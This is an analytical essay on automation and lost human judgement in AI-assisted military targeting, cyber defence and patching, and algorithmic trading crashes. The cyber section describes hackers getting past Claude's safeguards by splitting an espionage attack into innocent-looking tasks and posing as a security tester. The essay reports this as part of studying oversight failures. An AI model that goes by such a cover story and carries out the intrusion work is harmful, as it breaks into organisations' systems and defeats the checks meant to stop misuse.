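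The review also found that the size of the attack created pressure. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmation. The teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent across the Pentagon, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

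AI therefore seems to have played a part, but the school was listed as a base because people had classified the site years earlier and failed to correct the record. Maven passed the error on, and some of its users trusted it to find such errors. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. After the strike, the company added features that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some.

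Early reports tended to blame either the machine or the people. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarised a March report by Semafor in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human failures. Later evidence supports them about where the error began, but only partly about why it wasn't caught. Somebody building a target list by hand might also have copied the old label. The case against Maven is that it helped staff process many more labels in the same time, and that some staff checked less because they trusted it.

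A United Nations fact-finding mission was harsher in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike.

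If the reported account is right, the people who approved the strike had authority and could easily have found the information that would have changed their minds, but they had no independent look at the site. Opening a recent satellite image might have taken a few minutes. This is a clear example of lost judgement, because the building had been there for years and would have been there the next day, so checking it mattered far more than striking a few minutes sooner.

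### Testimony on human approval

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of members of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

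Their warning is reasonable, and the Minab strike supports it. But no serving officer or reviewer was on the witness list, so the hearing added more to the argument about approval than to the evidence of what happened in Central Command's operations rooms. To establish what happened there, Congress would need the numbers of reviewers and refusals, and the Pentagon's own report.

The Pentagon may not have records of which strikes used AI. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had said so publicly about particular strikes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when reporters later asked about civilian deaths in Iraq that year, the Pentagon replied that it could not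 determine whether AI had been used. Without such records, nobody can compare errors in strikes that used AI with errors in those that did not. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, but without that comparison, a rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction does not show that Maven caused them.

Some critics think approval also neglects whether a lawful strike should go ahead. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting practice a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a community against the force that needs its help. Software that ranks targets by military value does not answer the policy adviser's question, and a reviewer with little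 time will probably drop that question first because no rule requires an answer. Summers concludes that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it.

### Did a rival's automation cause the haste?

Hamas's rockets and Iran's missiles and drones were fast enough to force air-defence crews to act quickly. Their speed does not explain why an Israeli officer would spend only 20 seconds reviewing a suspected militant's name, or why American planners would not re-check a compound on their own target list.

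American officers do sometimes point to enemy automation. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want to replace people in decisions to strike, and gave the example of a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement. Even if he is right about Iran's aims, such a weapon would not help Iran plan an air campaign faster. Officials who praised Maven's speed during the war did not claim that it was catching up with an Iranian equivalent.

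The need to act faster than a human enemy is a more plausible reason. Cooper said the tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". An attacker who destroys missile launchers and command posts within hours leaves the defender less able to respond, whether or not the defender uses software. The first premise, that the faster side gains, therefore probably applied in Iran. But the second premise did not, and without it the pressure should ease once one side is far ahead. A force that has cut its planning from weeks to hours against a slower enemy usually has time to spend another hour verifying a target. The United States also chose when to begin the war, although its planners may have had reasons to prefer that day.

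Fleeting targets partly explain why review time shrank. A mobile launcher may drive away minutes after a drone spots it, and the vehicle in Barisha appeared in the middle of a raid. Waiting for a full review would often mean losing such a target. In Gaza, officers also wanted to know when a man had entered a particular house, but they chose homes largely because people return to them, and urgency does not easily explain a gap of hours between the alert and the bomb. Urgency does not explain the Minab strike at all. The Pentagon has not said how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran could move, so the share of the campaign that urgency explains is unknown.

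There is much better evidence that the army demanded a large number of targets. Before October 2023, Abraham's sources said, the Israeli army listed only senior commanders as people it could bomb in their homes, and officers investigated each one at length. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army extended the list to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank. The list grew from a few dozen possible targets to tens of thousands, and the army turned to software because people could not investigate so many. One officer recalled constant pressure from superiors to "bring us more targets".

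Israeli officers saw a shortage of targets as a problem before the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, described people as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Both men were concerned that Israel would run out of targets to bomb, not that Hamas would choose its own targets sooner.

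In Iran, the demand came from an administration that wanted an overwhelming first day. The United States and Israel declared that they had hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the American-led coalition against Islamic State had in its first six months, according to an Airwars analysis quoted in Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. But the wish for a massive opening attack predates the software. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so planners in 2003 reached somewhat under half of it without modern AI.

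The tools themselves probably raised the demand for targets. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left intelligence unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that clears such a backlog saves labour, so an army would want it even if it had no rival. With it, commanders can ask for a thousand targets where they might previously have asked for a few hundred. Each additional target needs a human check, but neither military seems to have increased its checking in proportion, and Central Command's civilian-harm team lost nine of its ten people.

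The effects of demand and tools are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. In the Israeli case, demand seems to have come first, since the officers describe a change of policy followed by heavier use of Lavender. But without Lavender, the army might have had to limit its new policy to the names its analysts could investigate. Of the causes compared earlier, command combined with labour-saving seems to fit both cases best, because leaders ordered a much larger campaign and software made it possible without many more staff.

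Competition with one rival, China, could weaken oversight in a war against another, Iran. According to Stanley's statement, deterring China is one aim of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. The American command for the Pacific also helps lead the project on AI agents for managing battles. A military that shortens its procedures to prepare for war with China may then use them against Iran. An investigator who looked only at Iran's capabilities would miss this cause.

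The public evidence for this is thin. Stanley's warning about China is about spending on energy and computing, and he does not say that Chinese officers choose targets faster. Project Maven began because there were too few people to watch drone video, and its early combat use was against Islamic State, which had no comparable software. Rivalry with China may well explain why the Pentagon has since spread Maven to every combatant command and pushed for new AI models within 30 days. But no public documents or testimony show that checks were skipped at Minab because planners accepted less verification as practice for a faster enemy. Israeli officers also reportedly checked some targets for only 20 seconds, though Israel was not preparing to fight China.

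## Cyber defence: acting before anyone has looked

Unlike the officers who chose targets in Gaza and Iran, people who defend computer networks face opponents who have automated much of their attack. They also routinely let software act before anyone has looked at the evidence. If the argument about machine rivals holds anywhere outside trading, it should hold in cyber defence.

### From alert to recovery

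Suppose an intruder steals the password of an accountant at a manufacturing firm and gets into their laptop at two in the morning. The firm has to detect the intruder and work out whether the alarm is real and how serious it is, which is called triage. It then has to contain the intruder by cutting off the affected machines and accounts, remove whatever the intruder installed, and recover by restoring and reconnecting its systems.

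| Step | What software commonly does alone | What people usually still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compares activity with known attacks and with normal behaviour | What to record and how sensitive to make the alarms |
| Triage | Groups related alerts and discards obvious false alarms | Whether an ambiguous alert is an attack |
| Contain | Disconnects a laptop, locks an account, stops a program | Whether to cut off a server, a factory or a whole site |
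| Remove | Deletes malware that it recognises | Whether the intruder has left another way in |
| Recover | Restores files from a backup | When to reconnect, and whom to tell |

Software might detect a password-stealing program on a laptop at 2:03 a.m. and by 2:04 cut the laptop off from everything except the security team's console. An analyst opens the case at 2:30, or at 9 a.m. if the firm has no night shift, and decides whether to reconnect it. The analyst can reverse the containment but doesn't have to approve it first (on the loop), while most later steps do need the analyst's approval (in the loop).

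Much of this automation follows fixed rules that people wrote in advance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would like to go further and, according to Futurescot, envisions AI agents that find and contain breaches at machine speed. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. He therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

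### How long defenders have

Once an intruder is inside a network, the time the defender has to respond depends on breakout time, which is how long the intruder takes to reach a second machine. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intruders fell from 62 minutes in 2023 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The average covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and in which the intruder reached a second machine, so it excludes those that software stopped at once.

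CrowdStrike has an interest in alarming figures because it sells software that responds quickly, which it also advertises as a way to meet the US government's new deadlines for repairing flaws. But it had much the same interest in 2023, so self-interest doesn't easily explain why the average has halved since then.

Defenders also race to repair flaws in their software before anyone uses them to break in. The time to exploit runs from a flaw's publication to the first known attack that uses it. *Patching by severity is over* (Heaton, 2026) cites a median of 840 days in 2018 and under two days now. Those figures come from Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding such flaws. Security researchers track the mean on a website called the Zero Day Clock. The Cipher Brief reports that this mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026.

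*Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes a thread in which Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times reporter, gave an even lower mean of minus seven days. The figure is negative because, on average, attacks began before the date from which the researchers count. Installing patches faster does not help against an attack that begins before the patch exists.

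These figures cover only the flaws that somebody has exploited. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, another security company, counted 100,000 flaws published in 2026, of which attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Recent averages may also be too low if researchers group flaws by year of publication. A flaw from June 2026 would then count only if someone had exploited it within six months, while one from 2018 would count even if that had taken eight years. This probably can't explain a fall from years to days, but it is a reason to doubt the forecast of one minute by 2028, which both Checkmarx and the Zero Day Clock give, perhaps from the same data.

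The typical organisation has not yet started patching faster in response to faster attackers. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which Heaton cites, found that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Tenable, a company that sells tools for finding unpatched systems, organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of those flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. They may have had more flaws to repair.

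### Intrusions run mostly by software

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It described the attacks that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic judged that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was helping a security firm test its defences. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

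Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, often making several requests a second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, or to choose which data to take. Even the attackers left the main decisions to people, which fits Lohn's distinction between fast technical steps and slow operations. They also had to check the results, because these sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information described as a secret discovery.

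Most of this comes from Anthropic's own account. Some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces others would need to check it. Anthropic sells AI and may benefit from a report of how capable its model is, although this report was also embarrassing because the company's safeguards had failed.

A year later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (a post of 24 November 2026) covered attacks since September. Martin reports that the government agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with programs that let AI agents probe a network by themselves. Security testers had built these programs for defensive exercises. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on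 the European Commission in October.

The NCSC found that these agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. It also found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacks. Their activity is noisy, so defenders can detect it easily, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

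### The cost of waiting for an analyst

A firm that lets software disconnect the accountant's laptop will sometimes cut off a healthy machine. A firm that waits for an analyst will sometimes give a real intruder time to spread. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, D the extra damage to expect from waiting if it is, and C the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine. On average, waiting costs p × D and acting at once costs (1 − p) × C. (An infected machine has to come off the network either way, so its downtime makes no difference.)

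Suppose, using invented numbers, that one alert in 20 is real and that an analyst needs half an hour to respond. In that time, a real intruder has an even chance of spreading to other machines, which would cost the firm $200,000. D is then $100,000, and waiting costs an average of $5,000 per alert. If a false alarm costs $500 in lost work, acting at once costs an average of $475. But if the alert concerns a server that runs the production line, and stopping it by mistake costs $250,000, acting at once costs an average of $237,500.

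| Alert | Chance it is real | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, analyst responds in 30 minutes | 5% | $5,000 | $475 |
| Laptop, analyst responds in 5 minutes | 5% | $500 | $475 |
| Factory server | 5% | $5,000 | $237,500 |
| Factory server, stronger evidence | 60% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Factory server, stronger evidence, faster intruder | 60% | $108,000 | $100,000 |

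Acting at once has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than C ÷ (C + D). For the laptop the threshold is about 0.5 per cent, so almost any suspicion justifies disconnecting it. For the server it is about 71 per cent.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the intruder's speed. If a faster intruder has a 90 per cent chance of spreading within half an hour, instead of 50 per cent, the threshold for the server drops to 58 per cent, and it becomes cheaper to stop the production line before anyone has looked. Here, the pressure in the argument comes directly from the rival's speed. The second row shows another response, which is to have an analyst respond within five minutes. If the intruder has only a 5 per cent chance of spreading by then, waiting costs almost the same as acting. The firm would need analysts on duty all night, so many firms will find software cheaper.

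The calculation treats each alert separately, which understates the danger of a faulty rule. One bad rule could disconnect 10,000 laptops in the same minute. At $500 each that would cost $5 million, and a firm with no working laptops would probably lose far more. A firm can limit the damage by capping the number of machines that software may disconnect without a person's approval.

An intruder who knows the rule can also exploit it, for example by faking an attack on the factory server so that the firm shuts down its own production. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists this exposure to manipulation among five things to consider before delegating an action to software. The others are how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, and how easily someone can verify that it was right.

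### Why firms delegate reversible actions first

Disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs little mainly because somebody can reconnect it. In the example, the mistake costs $500 if an analyst reconnects the laptop within half a day. If nobody looks at the case for a working week, it costs about ten times as much, and acting at once is hardly cheaper than waiting. The firm still needs people to review the software's decisions, but they can do so after the software acts and still change the outcome.

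A later review cannot undo the harm if the software has wiped the only copy of a database, or attacked a computer that turns out to belong to a hospital whose network the intruder was using. The Cipher Brief argues that human review in cyber defence can be a disadvantage, but it still calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from those that spread. It mainly criticises the use of reviewers who cannot verify what they approve, because they delay the response without making it safer.

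Reversing an action on a computer doesn't always undo its effects on the people who depend on it. A hospital can reconnect its patient monitors after ten minutes, but it may have missed an emergency in the meantime. Routine steps can also destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder. Under guidance from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, federal agencies should therefore collect the evidence they need before they install critical patches, as Inside Privacy explains, and they have 24 hours to do both.

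### Patching with less testing

A careful organisation tests a patch on a copy of its systems, then installs it on a few machines, and only then on the rest. Cutting these tests can remove judgement from the decision even if a person still approves the patch, as with autonomous weapons.

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using language models and AI agents to do this. So while defenders test a patch before installing it, attackers may already know about the flaw.

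The number of patches has also grown, because AI finds flaws quickly and cheaply. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, The Straits Times reported, citing the security company Qualys. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that sells automated security testing, said emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

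On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Agencies must start following its timetable by 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services. The previous rule allowed 14 days for recent flaws that attackers were known to be using, Tenable notes.

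Four factors determine the deadline: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate every step of the attack, and whether success would give them total or partial control. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that flaws that are dangerous on at least three of these counts fall under the three-day rule. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes him explaining that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited".

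Here an official rule gives defenders less time because their opponents can automate, as the argument's third premise predicts. CISA (2026) also warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. FedRAMP went further and told cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless evidence shows otherwise. It treats the deadlines as maximums and wants providers to act much faster.

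But at one large agency, only 1 per cent of the flaws fell under CISA's three-day rule, and more than 60 per cent could wait until the next major upgrade. An agency can also get a longer deadline by taking a system off the internet. Butera said CISA decided against a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. Three days is usually enough to try a patch on a few machines first. By spending less effort on minor flaws, staff may even be able to examine urgent patches more carefully than before.

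AI could also do more of the repair and testing. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the teams' systems had to work without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and wrote acceptable repairs for about two-thirds, Ghanem reports. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and repaired 11 of them.

If one AI writes a patch and another checks it, the safety of the result depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Ghanem uses a formula from earlier work on software reliability to show this. The share of patches that are faulty and pass the check equals the writer's error rate times the checker's, plus their covariance, which measures how far both tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose 10 per cent of patches are faulty and the checker in general misses 10 per cent of faults. If the mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of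 patches are faulty and pass the check. If both AIs learned from the same code and the checker misses half of this writer's faults, the figure is 5 per cent. Ghanem thinks shared training makes such overlap likely, but nobody has measured it across writing, defending and testing software.

Human approval of these changes can also be a formality. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme, which ProPublica exposed in 2025, that used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. Because foreign access was restricted, Americans known as "digital escorts" formally made the changes, but they often did not understand them. Microsoft set up this nominal approval to save money and comply with the restrictions, not to keep up with a fast attacker.

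### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software gets frequent small updates for detecting new attack techniques. The company used to send these to all its customers at once because attackers change their techniques quickly. Customers could delay new versions of the software itself, but not these updates.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out an update that needed 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing one from a part of memory that it should not have used, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike checked such updates automatically, but a bug in the checker let this one through. Earlier tests had also missed the mismatch because they never used the 21st item.

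CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed 8.5 million computers, under 1 per cent of all those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Withdrawing the update did not repair most of the crashed computers, because a machine that crashes every time it starts usually cannot download a correction. Technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand, often one machine at a time, so the update was harder to reverse than it had looked.

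CrowdStrike's failure supports the argument better than Knight Capital's does. If Knight hurried, it did so to keep its customers, whereas CrowdStrike had deliberately built a fast channel with little human review to keep up with attackers. But CrowdStrike released every update just as quickly, whether or not the threat was urgent. In this case, no attacker was about to exploit the delay that trying the update on a few thousand machines first would have caused, and CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases.

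### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 raised the same suspicion about hurried patching. On 11 November Microsoft's e-mail and office services failed around the world. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November Apple and the hotel company Marriott had problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network it uses for classified messages.

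Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patching. In October AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and officials had urged organisations to update their systems. Clayton told Fox News that this patching had caused some systems, including the NSA's, to "not come back up" as expected, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported.

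The NSA said only that the network had failed "during scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements could be true if staff installed the patches during planned maintenance. In that case, the NSA had more than two weeks after the alert and some time for testing, so its outage is not a clear example of a patch installed within hours. The agency has not published how it tested the patches.

The cause of other outages is less certain. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said that AI had not caused the outage, but did not explain what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update. McAfee cites a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to close gaps found by AI had caused the outages. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled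 by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials at a House hearing on 18 November repeatedly blamed patching but did not say that AI had found the flaws.

The government and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, objected that they were connected because everyone was "frantically patching systems". The outages could have a common cause even if none led to another, but so far the NSA's is the only one that a named official has linked to particular patches.

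Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepted that faster patching could cause more outages but called the pace vital for security. As with the laptop, an outage of a few hours may do less harm than leaving a dangerous flaw open. The comparison is harder to make for an air traffic network, where a failure affects millions of people who had no part in the decision. On 22 November Clayton predicted further outages as organisations replace ageing systems, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

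### Speed or good practice

The first three premises fit cyber defence better than they fit anything in Gaza or Iran. Attackers use automation, a slow defender can lose a network in half an hour, and CISA cites this automation as a reason for shorter deadlines. Yet the NCSC thinks good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. If so, most victims could have stopped their attackers without matching their speed.

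The agency gives the example of a forgotten key, a credential that lets anyone who finds it into a system. An intruder might once have overlooked it for years, but AI can find it in minutes. A firm that has deleted its old keys is safe from this however fast the attacker is, and its staff can do the work carefully before any attack begins. Requiring a second proof of identity and taking unneeded systems off the internet help in the same way. Patching faster would also do nothing about breaches that don't start with a software flaw. Verizon found that about 31 per cent of breaches started with one.

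The NCSC's view has limits. Good practice includes installing patches promptly, so the advice involves some haste. The agency also probably sees a larger share of noisy attacks than of quiet ones. Organisations have had such advice for years without following it, so a firm that discovers its neglect during an attack may have to hurry.

That neglect has its own causes. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. John Cosgrove, a security consultant, told Reuters that banks had used AI to cut costs and had let technical problems build up, and that AI-driven changes had then made those problems urgent. At the November hearing, Walkinshaw complained that the government had drastically cut CISA's staff and budget while attacks were increasing. As at Knight Capital, long neglect seems to have made speed more dangerous.

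Newer AI may weaken the case for relying on good practice alone. A week after its statement on familiar weaknesses, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If AI regularly finds unknown flaws, a well-run firm will also have to contain intruders it could not have kept out.

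How much judgement defenders lose by hurrying depends on the task. An analyst who checks a disconnected laptop half an hour later can still correct almost any mistake, but a bank that skips testing a patch for its payment system loses its best chance to notice a fault before customers do. The fourth premise therefore applies more to patching than to containment, although software most often acts alone in containment.

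The fifth premise, that the rival responds in the same way, has the least support. Attackers automate because it is cheap and lets them try many targets, and they would do so even if defenders never sped up. They also had little oversight to give up, since a criminal whose software fails against 99 firms can still profit from the hundredth. If defenders' software disconnects easily detected intruders within seconds, attackers have a reason to become harder to detect, which may mean moving more slowly.

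## When both sides are automated: flash crashes and flash wars

The fifth premise is that when one side speeds up, its rival speeds up too. Trading firms have done this for years, for example by paying for ever faster links between Chicago and New York.

People who worry about automated war usually fear that two automated systems will set each other off within seconds, each reacting to the other's last move, before anyone can step in. The precedent they usually cite is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010.

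### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about European government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index of large American companies down about 2.5 per cent. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks another index of large companies, the S&P 500. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official report. The SEC wrote that report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

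At 2:32 a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size, done partly by hand, had taken the company about five hours.

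High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their buying and selling raised the trading volume, so the algorithm, which aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, sold faster. Its rule rested on the assumption that heavy trading meant many willing buyers. The rule alone could make the algorithm's selling accelerate only if each contract it sold led to more than 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9 per cent of 11 is about one. That is unlikely if buyers keep the contracts, but much less unlikely if they resell them within seconds.

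Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same contracts among themselves, which the official report compared to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. When the market reopened, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. By 3:08 the contract was nearly back to its pre-crash price.

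Individual shares had a separate crisis while the E-mini was recovering. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically because prices had moved too far, and people had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were errors, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could handle only a few shares. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Automated selling had started the trouble, but at this stage prices collapsed partly because machines had stopped and people could not take over quickly enough.

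### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These were the most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very few contracts. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

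Fast traders also traded in much the same way during the crash on 6 May as on the days before, usually buying just as the price began to rise and selling just as it began to fall. Slower market makers changed how they traded. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) put more weight on the hot-potato trading and concluded that fast traders made the fall worse. Both findings can be true, because a trader who always sells into a falling market can deepen a crash without doing anything unusual.

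These findings limit what the crash can show about the fifth premise. The fast traders did not become more aggressive in response to one another, and their share of trading fell from 34 to 29 per cent. The programs followed rules that worked on ordinary days but together caused damage during the crash. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a result faster than people can understand it, but not that each side's speed drove the other to go faster.

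Critics and the Chicago exchange disputed the official explanation, Fortune (2016) reported. In 2015 the American authorities added a suspect, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell E-minis that day, and the program changed them more than 81,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. A judge sentenced him to a year's home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported.

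But Sarao had cancelled the orders by 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues studied the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They thought that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that one huge, clumsily executed sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it.

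Aldrich and colleagues also raised a doubt about the five-second pause. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the reports as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices they saw, and returned when they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea tentative, and the regulators did not think late data was the main cause. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest that the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line broke down, so the fund that was selling could reach buyers in only one market.

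Analysts have not understood later crashes any better. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (2022), the official report on the violent swings in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 found no single clear cause.

### Crashes too short to see

After the 2010 crash, the data company Nanex found that individual shares often crashed or spiked within thousandths of a second. Its founder then worked with the physicist Neil Johnson and others to count every case in which a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or about 15 per trading day across the American market.

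Johnson and colleagues thought these events were too fast for people to take part in and too brief for news to explain. They attributed them to "crowds" of predatory algorithms competing with one another. They also found that the events became more common when the whole market was unstable, and suggested that the small crashes might contribute to the large ones. Cartlidge and Cliff found this explanation persuasive. They reasoned that a spike that reverses at once would need two opposite pieces of news in the same second, so the cause must be how the trading programs interact.

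A simpler possibility is that a single large order causes the crash. Suppose people are offering to buy a share at $20.00, $19.98, $19.96 and so on down to $19.80, for 100 shares at each price. Someone sends one order to sell 1,100 shares at whatever price is available. It uses up all eleven offers at once, and the price drops ten times in a row, losing 1 per cent. This meets Johnson's definition of a crash, even though no algorithm has reacted to another.

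In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order of this kind accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events they studied. Large orders are more common in a financial crisis, which could explain why small crashes and general instability coincide without one causing the other. Prices fully recovered within the next 100 trades in fewer than 40 per cent of cases, so many of the events were not the instant reversals that Cartlidge and Cliff had in mind.

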